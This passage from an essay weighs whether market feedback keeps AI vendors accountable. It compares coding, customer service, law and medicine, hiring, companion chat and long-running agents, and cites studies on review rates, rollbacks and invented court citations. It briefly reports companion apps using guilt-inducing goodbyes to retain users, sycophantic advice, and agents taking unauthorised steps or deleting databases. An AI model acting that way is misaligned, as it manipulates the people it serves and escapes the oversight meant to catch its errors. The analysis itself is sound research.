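These arrangements are still market feedback as long as a vendor can refuse to take part and still sell to other buyers. A law firm that buys only certified software is making an ordinary purchasing decision. SOC 2 is close to compulsory for some suppliers, but a supplier without it can still look for customers who don't require it. A marketplace's penalty is also market feedback if sellers can go elsewhere. If one marketplace controls most of the trade, its rules closely resemble a regulator's, but voters can't change them.

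Under SB 315, the state, rather than the customer, requires an audit. With compulsory insurance, lawmakers decide who must buy it, while insurers set the price and many of the conditions. Even voluntary liability insurance depends on the state, since a company has no reason to insure against claims that no court would uphold.

Private arrangements can lead to public rules or delay them. Trout accepts that effective private regulation might discourage governments from developing expertise, though he thinks the threat of government action can also make private rules work better. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and later lobbied to require airbags in new cars. Once that became law, even drivers who would never have paid extra for airbags got them.

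## Fields of use compared

How much buyers need outside help depends on what they use AI for. A programmer whose assistant breaks her code usually finds out within minutes, while an employer whose software rejects a good applicant may never find out.

The table scores six fields of use on six questions. Strong means the condition usually holds, partial that it holds for some failures or some buyers, and weak that it mostly fails. The scores are the author's reading of the evidence, not measurements, and another reader could reasonably score several of them one level higher or lower.

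| Field | Does the buyer see failures? | Can she judge the work? | Can she trace the cause? | Does she buy again? | Is the damage limited? | Does she bear the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistance | Strong: programs crash and tests fail | Strong: most users can read code | Partial: model and tool may come from different companies | Strong: monthly payments and ready rivals | Strong: developers can restore the old version | Strong: companies repair their own bugs |
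| Customer service | Partial: some customers complain | Strong: the company knows its own policies | Partial: poor records hide some causes | Strong: most companies are already talking to other suppliers | Partial: one fault can reach thousands of customers | Partial: customers lose money, the company loses goodwill |
| Legal research and medical advice | Partial: courts catch invented cases but miss other errors | Partial: lawyers can, most patients can't | Partial: users know their tool, but other buyers seldom learn it | Strong: people use the same tool repeatedly | Partial: one case or patient at a time, but some harm is permanent | Partial: patients do, but lawyers share it with clients |
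| Hiring and eligibility decisions | Weak: nobody follows up the people rejected | Weak: the buyer can't compare them with those accepted | Weak: the ranking or the buyer's own threshold may be at fault | Partial: contracts come up for renewal, but switching is expensive | Partial: each decision is small, but the error repeats | Weak: applicants and claimants bear it |
| Companion and personal-advice chat | Weak: users can't see how other advice would have turned out | Weak: agreeable answers seem helpful | Strong: one company often runs the whole app | Strong: people use it daily and can cancel | Partial: one user at a time, but the harm can be grave | Strong: it falls mostly on the user |
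| Long-running agents with live access | Partial: deletions are obvious, unauthorised steps are not | Partial: buyers are often experts, but the logs are too long to read | Weak: several companies supply parts | Partial: an agent that knows the business is hard to replace | Weak: it can act faster than anyone can stop it | Partial: outsiders suffer too |

A seller loses a customer over a failure only if the customer notices it, traces it and leaves. The chances of these steps multiply, so counting the strong scores in a table row would be misleading. If a strong score means a 0.8 chance, a partial one 0.4 and a weak one 0.02, two strong scores and a weak one give a 1.3% chance of losing the customer, while three partial scores give 6.4%.

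### Coding assistance

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Their average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output was also rising for other reasons, and the study's main estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by 1.46.

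Managers would have found few signs of worse work. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. But people reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and they were checking less. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automatic reviews spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they accept that their measures miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on AI spending.

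The company did change vendors. Its developers moved from Cursor to mostly Claude Code, and it dropped Cursor in February 2026. The study gives no reason for the change, and Claude Code may simply have been more capable.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI tools further towards the people who use the software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each with a similar developer from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended:

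| Outcome | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that three of the four app marketplaces they examined received more new apps, but people's total use of new apps in the apps' first three months did not rise in any of the four. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

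A developer comparing two assistants can see within a day how much code each one writes. Releases take much longer, and they depend on her colleagues as well as the assistant. Vendors therefore get their fastest feedback on the outcomes that are the weakest evidence of whether the software was worth making.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. With equal weights, which is a simplification, a stage then produces

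Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the output from the stage before and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Multiplying A by 2.8 raises Y by only 24%, and even an unlimited A would raise it by only 26%. A company that wants more has to speed up the human stage, and the easiest way to do that is to review less. Some open-source projects seem to review very little already. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who did not own the code received less scrutiny than those from core members.

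### Customer service

A company that puts an AI agent in front of its customers can check what the agent told them against its own policies, as Air Canada could have done with its chatbot. Sinch, which sells messaging and calling systems to companies, surveyed 2,527 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), 74% of the organisations that had deployed an agent had shut one down or rolled it back because of a governance failure. Leaks of personal data accounted for 31 of those 74 percentage points, invented answers or risks to the brand for 21, and being unable to audit what the agent had done for 17.

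Among organisations that called their safeguards fully mature, the figure was 81%. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals failures that other companies miss. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* quotes Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, as saying that the most advanced organisations are "seeing failures sooner". If so, buyers get better at noticing failures as they gain experience, which strengthens market discipline. The figure could also mean that the safeguards don't work very well. Morris leaned towards this view too when he said that better governance alone was not enough, and Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) traces the failures to the systems underneath the safeguards.

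The survey gives some support to the first reading, because 77% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. Part of the difference may also come from companies with mature safeguards running more agents. Sinch found that in financial services these companies were the furthest along in deployment. If each agent had a 30% chance of being withdrawn, the chance of withdrawing at least one would be 76% for a company with four agents and 83% for a company with five.

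Sinch has a commercial interest in the second reading. It sells communications infrastructure, paid for the survey, and concludes that satisfaction with that infrastructure predicts success with AI better than anything else it measured. Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) says that an independent panel recruited the respondents, but their answers are self-reported, and nobody audited the rollbacks.

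An organisation that withdraws an agent may remain its vendor's customer. Of the organisations that had rolled one back, 91% had evaluated a new communications provider or were doing so, but 86% of all respondents had talked to other providers in the past year. Since 62% had deployed an agent and 74% of those had rolled one back, about 46% of the sample had rolled back an agent. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 82% of the remaining respondents were also considering other providers, only about nine points fewer. These providers carry the messages and may not have made the AI. ITPro also reports that 98% of respondents were increasing their AI investment.

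### Legal research and medical advice

Lawyers who use AI sometimes cite cases that don't exist, and courts have become a public check on this error. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), and 1,398 by May 2026. By 12 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. A separate British tracker reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

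American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers using AI, more mistakes and more careful checking could all have contributed to the rise. Nobody knows how many invented citations went unchallenged.

Courts are good at catching false citations because the opposing lawyer gains by exposing them and the judge needs to know whether the cases exist. The lawyer who files a false citation also pays for part of the harm. The median sum in American lawyer cases was $3,000, but UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes one lawyer whom a court ordered to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time it spent on the lawyer's fabrications.

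Opposing lawyers and judges can both fail to catch invented citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over custody of a dog. The woman's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The man's lawyer missed them and put them into a draft order, which the trial court adopted. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that the man had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted the order. Judges' offices also put invented material into orders themselves. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order contained invented material, after a law clerk had used an AI tool.

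The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Invented cases are the easiest to catch because a search for them finds nothing, so misrepresentations of real cases are probably more common than these figures suggest. Paying for specialist legal research tools doesn't remove the problem. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that they hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

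The database also does little to help lawyers choose between vendors. In 466 of the 587 American lawyer entries (79%), the database does not identify the tool, or the court only implied that the lawyer had used AI. The lawyer who made the mistake knows which product she used, but the next firm to buy it usually doesn't know it was involved. Another 885 entries involve people who represented themselves, most of whom could not have judged the research even if they had checked it.

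Much legal work, including advice on whether to sue, never reaches an opponent, and medical advice has no opponent either. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the language models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used any source they liked. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a patient who leaves out an important symptom won't know that the advice rests on an incomplete account, and she can't learn this from a vendor's high test score.

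### Hiring and eligibility decisions

Employers and public agencies rarely learn what became of the people their software turned away. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to determine, without human involvement, that thousands of claimants had committed fraud. The state discovered the errors only when it later reviewed 22,427 of these decisions and found that 93% were wrong.

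MiDAS was much simpler than current AI, but the agency was in a similar position to an employer using screening software. The claimants had not chosen the system and could not take their claims to another state agency. The agency demanded repayment and penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits, so the errors brought it money. As in the lawsuit against Workday, the pressure to change came largely from the people harmed and their lawyers.

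### Companion and personal-advice chat

Users of companion apps, which offer an AI character as a friend or partner, can usually leave whenever they like, but some apps use the conversation itself to make leaving harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) analysed 1,200 goodbyes across six popular apps. In about two in five, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at what they would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

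The same replies also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. The vendor therefore holds users' attention now but may lose them as subscribers later. If it judges app changes by conversation length, it will see the gain first. It could also drop the tactics people resent and keep the gentler ones, which would reduce the loss of users without making the vendor much more honest.

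### Long-running agents with live access

People who supervise many agents have less time to examine what each one does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often a human other than the author reviewed pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The rate stayed at about 80% for work without detectable AI involvement. It was typically about 8 points lower for work with AI, but that gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. The rate for "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though only to about 40% in a fixed set of active projects. The scale of agent use therefore seems to matter more than whether people use AI at all.

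These figures are for code that someone could still inspect before it goes live. An agent that issues refunds or changes a database may leave nothing to review until after it has acted.

Buyers can respond to a failure by giving the agent less to do. The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of companies will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance failures, according to IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*. Demoting an agent would limit the damage and might reduce the vendor's revenue from it, but the buyer could keep paying the same vendor.

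### What separates the strong fields from the weak

The buyer's ability to judge the work best matches the ranking of the fields. It is strong in coding and customer service, partial in law and medicine, and weak in hiring and companion chat. Whether buyers can see failures matches the ranking almost as well, and the two factors are hard to separate because a buyer who can't judge the work also overlooks its faults. Customer service suggests that the ability to judge matters more. A company sees only some of its agent's mistakes, but it can learn from a sample because it can open any conversation and tell whether the answer was right.

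Companion chat shows how little the other conditions achieve when users struggle to judge quality. The user knows which company runs the app, pays it every month and suffers most of the harm. Yet she has trouble telling good advice from pleasant advice, as the experiments on sycophancy found, so by continuing to pay she may reward pleasant advice. Repeat purchase, the condition economists' models of reputation rely on most, differs least across the six fields, since none scores weak on it.

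Long-running agents are an exception to this pattern because many of their buyers are experts who notice at once when an agent deletes a database. The difficulty is that the damage happens before buyers can react, and several companies may share the blame.

Legal research has improved slightly since 2024 on one kind of error, because judges now criticise lawyers who fail to check their opponents' citations. Coding has changed more, and for the worse. In 2024 many programmers used AI mainly to suggest lines of code, which they accepted or rejected one at a time, so they looked at everything the product wrote. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were AI-authored rose from almost zero before the target to about 90% by April 2026.

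Coding still ranks first in the table because it has tests, restorable versions and expert users. That advantage shrinks when an assistant can act on live systems, as the one at PocketOS could.
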